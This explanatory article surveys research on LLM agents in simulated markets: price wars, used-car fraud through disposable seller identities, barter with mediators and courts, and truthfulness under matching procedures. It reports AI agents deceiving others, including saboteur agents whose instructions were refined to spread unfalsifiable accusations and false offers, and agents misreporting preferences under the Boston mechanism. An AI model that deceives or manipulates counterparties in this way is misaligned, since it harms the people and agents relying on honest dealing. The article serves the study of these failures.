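As a safeguard, Karten and colleagues instructed some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. With Gemini, bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five firms had this instruction. With GPT 5.4, more than 80% of firms failed when three had the instruction, compared with 67% when none did. When customers compared all five firms, over 65% failed with every model, even if every firm had the instruction.

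The safeguard is costly for customers, who paid 1.45 to 2.69 times the unit cost in the stable runs. Firms that refuse to follow price cuts may also be hard to tell apart from a cartel. The researchers' overall measure, the Economic Alignment Score, would not distinguish the two. It averages stability, integrity, welfare and profitability, but the welfare part measures the market's survival rate, not what customers gain. A cartel with a steady monopoly price could do well on every part except integrity, which measures fraud.

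Karten and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in both of their simulated markets. Its overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60. In The Crash, it held its price at about twice the unit cost, and 68% of its untrained competitors survived, whereas none had survived before it was trained. However, it had trained against opponents that did not adapt, in the same kind of market used for the test. A competitor that learned how reliably it held its price could slightly undercut it and take its customers.

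### Nine used-car dealers with one owner

The second simulation, "The Lemon Market", has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars. One owner controls three, six or nine of the sellers as false identities and advertises poor cars as better ones. Each buyer sees up to five listings. After a purchase, the buyer's agent can vote the seller up or down, and a seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When a false identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the owner replaces that identity with a new one whose reputation starts at 0.8.

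This lets an owner profit from fraud repeatedly. Suppose the owner sells cars worth 5,000 each as good ones for 30,000. If the starting score counts as eight upvotes and two downvotes, and each new downvote displaces an old upvote, one identity can cheat six buyers before its score falls below 0.3. The owner has then collected 150,000 more than the cars were worth and can start again.

The buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three false sellers, their owner's share of revenue stayed below 5% for all three buyer models, and with nine it reached 10% to 17%. But buyers also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers probably lost business too.

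The ratings contained useful information that the buyers didn't use consistently. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while those of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A rule against buying from anyone below 0.7 would have excluded many of the false identities, but not the new ones that started at 0.8.

Karten and colleagues instructed some buyers to check each price and reputation against the description. With six false sellers, this reduced the owner's share of revenue by about 30%. Reinforcement learning added little. The trained buyer detected 92% of false sellers, up from 88%, but the rate had varied between 87% and 95% during training.

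### Contracts, courts and a mediator

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) studied a more direct kind of cheating, in which an agent takes the other side's goods and gives nothing in return. In their market, 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods. Each agent can make one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumes. A one-for-one swap therefore leaves both sides 2 better off. An agent that cheats gets a unit worth 3 and keeps its own, while its victim loses the 1 it spent making the unit it gave away.

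The agents could always send messages. Ng and Shen then added one rule at a time. From round 51 they introduced programs that always cheated, and there were 16 of these programs by round 151. The table shows the average gain per honest agent.

| Added rule | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
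| Regulator with automatic fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under mediation, either side can hand a trade to a mediator, a neutral part of the software. If both do, the mediator exchanges the goods, so neither side can cheat. If only one does, the mediator follows a rule the agents chose by vote at the start, such as cancelling the trade. Mediation is free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades.

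Contracts were less popular. Two agents could sign a binding agreement, and one that failed to deliver had to pay the other 6. Agents rejected or ignored 1,448 of the 4,817 contracts proposed, and broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. The penalty was the same for trades of any size, so an agent might still gain by breaking a contract if it could swap three undelivered units elsewhere for goods worth 9.

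A victim could also go to court for a fee of 1. If the victim won, it received 3 and the cheat paid 5. If it lost, it paid another 2. Filing was worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 60%. With private sanctions, an agent could spend 1 to make a cheat lose 3, but it gained nothing itself, so each agent did better by leaving the punishment to others.

Trade volume is a poor measure of how well these rules worked. The agents made 12,563 trades with no added rule, 8,330 under mediation and 2,717 with contracts. Honest agents gained the most under mediation, even with a third fewer trades than with no added rule. Those under mediation were already ahead in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating program arrived, so protection from those programs can't explain the whole advantage.

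### An accusation that no record can disprove

Ng and Shen next replaced the simple cheating programs with language-model saboteurs and rewrote their instructions six times to make them more harmful to honest agents. The final version reduced honest agents' gains under mediation by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350.

Earlier saboteurs had made accusations that agents could check against the public record of trades. The most harmful ones mentioned a real trade and added a claim about motives, for example that a trading partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Agents could use the record to confirm the trade but not to disprove the accusation. The saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 tempting offers they never meant to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

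Honest agents' gains in the market dipped each time a new group of saboteurs arrived, then returned towards their previous level within 10 to 20 rounds as the agents learned to avoid the newcomers or use the mediator. By contrast, agents in the markets with a court or private sanctions did not recover from the simple cheating programs.

Each result comes from a single run, and chance could matter a great deal. One sign of this is that the first version of the saboteurs' instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14%, a larger change than the best attack caused. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs accidentally helped trade. Ng and Shen call a rule robust if it holds up better than no rule under the same attack, but all their reported tests of the language-model saboteurs used mediation.

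### Submitting a ranking instead of negotiating

Free negotiation can leave agents with unsuitable partners even if no one cheats. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with central matching, in which applicants submit rankings and a fixed procedure assigns the places. Agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash represented five applicants and five companies, schools or nurseries that each had one place.

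Whether an applicant should tell the truth depends on the procedure. Suppose Dara and Emil both rank the schools X, Y, Z, and Finn ranks them Y, X, Z. School X prefers Dara, then Emil, then Finn, and school Y prefers Emil, then Finn, then Dara. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first fills its places from the applicants who ranked it first, and these decisions are final. Dara gets X, Finn gets Y, and Emil is left with Z. Emil would have got Y if he had falsely ranked it first.

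Under deferred acceptance, schools hold places provisionally. When X rejects Emil, he applies to Y, which prefers him to Finn and gives him the place. He gets the same place he would have got by lying under the Boston mechanism, and the procedure is strategy-proof for all applicants. The outcome is also stable, meaning no applicant and school would both rather have each other than their current match.

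Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the researchers paired agents at random to negotiate, the agents reached a stable result in at most 60% of trials. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few settings they nearly always reached a stable result. A procedure in which applicants choose in random order was efficient for the applicants in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% when agents negotiated in random pairs.

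The agents were usually truthful when honesty was the best strategy. In two settings that allowed a comparison with people, they submitted their true rankings 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, while people in an earlier experiment did so about 55% of the time. When applicants chose in random order, the agents were truthful 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% in studies of people. But under the Boston mechanism, agents often lied and often gained by it.

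But a strategy-proof procedure did not always make the agents truthful. In top trading cycles, applicants can trade their priorities at different schools. Honesty is again the best strategy, but Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. It was more truthful under a modified version of deferred acceptance in which lying can sometimes help an applicant. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the researchers described the task as a job market than when they described it as a choice of school or nursery.

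Some agents mentioned the names of mechanisms or their best strategies, although the instructions included neither. This suggests that they relied partly on published descriptions, which would not help them with a new procedure. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off, and the results might change with it on.

### From a simulation to a working market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement argues that researchers can't safely answer questions about manipulation in live markets. In a simulation, they can try an attack without taking anyone's money, and change one rule while keeping everything else the same. But as with the simulated electricity bidders, finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen in practice. Here, that depends on details such as the cash tax in The Crash.

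The agents in the restaurant market did not learn from earlier purchases. In a deployed market, customers might abandon an agent that kept overpaying, and sellers would adjust to whatever agents favoured.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which AI agents traded real people's belongings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, volunteers told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with them. In some versions of the market, Anthropic gave some participants agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 and others agents that used the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that people with stronger agents got better deals, while those with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical. But if users can't tell that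 they got a bad deal, an operator can't rely on complaints to find out whether its market works.

### What the safeguards ask of an operator

Most safeguards give the operator more control over what agents can do. David Rothschild, a researcher on the restaurant simulation, told Microsoft that tightly constraining agents adds some safety, but he still favours more open markets.

Randomising the order of offers is the easiest measure to implement, because the operator only has to hold offers until a deadline and then shuffle them. This delays the customer slightly and removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't make an agent compare the offers. If the agent still takes the first one it sees, the customer in the earlier example pays 12, 10 or 8 with equal probability, and no restaurant has a reason to lower its price. Random order also rewards sellers for opening extra accounts. One of three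 sellers has a one in three chance of coming first, but opening two more accounts raises its chance to three in five.

To make reputation harder to rebuild, the operator can charge for new accounts or start them with a low score. In the used-car example, a fee would have to exceed 150,000 to make six frauds unprofitable, and an honest dealer who earns 1,000 per car would need 150 sales to recover it. A limit on early sales would be easier on newcomers. If a new seller could sell only one car until the first buyer had reported on it, a fraudulent identity would gain 25,000 instead of 150,000. The operator would also have to keep sellers from buying their own cars to leave good reviews.

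If the operator verified identities, a seller's record would follow its owner from one account to the next. As with preventing false-name bids in auctions, this requires identity checks that users dislike, and the operator has to turn away people who can't supply documents. A buyer also couldn't tell from a verified identity whether a seller's description was true.

Guaranteed execution places the greatest burden on the operator, who must take responsibility for the exchange itself. Ng and Shen's mediator could do this easily because the software tracked exactly what each agent owned and could transfer it instantly. A real operator can hold the buyer's money until the car arrives, but someone still has to decide whether the car is in the condition the seller promised.
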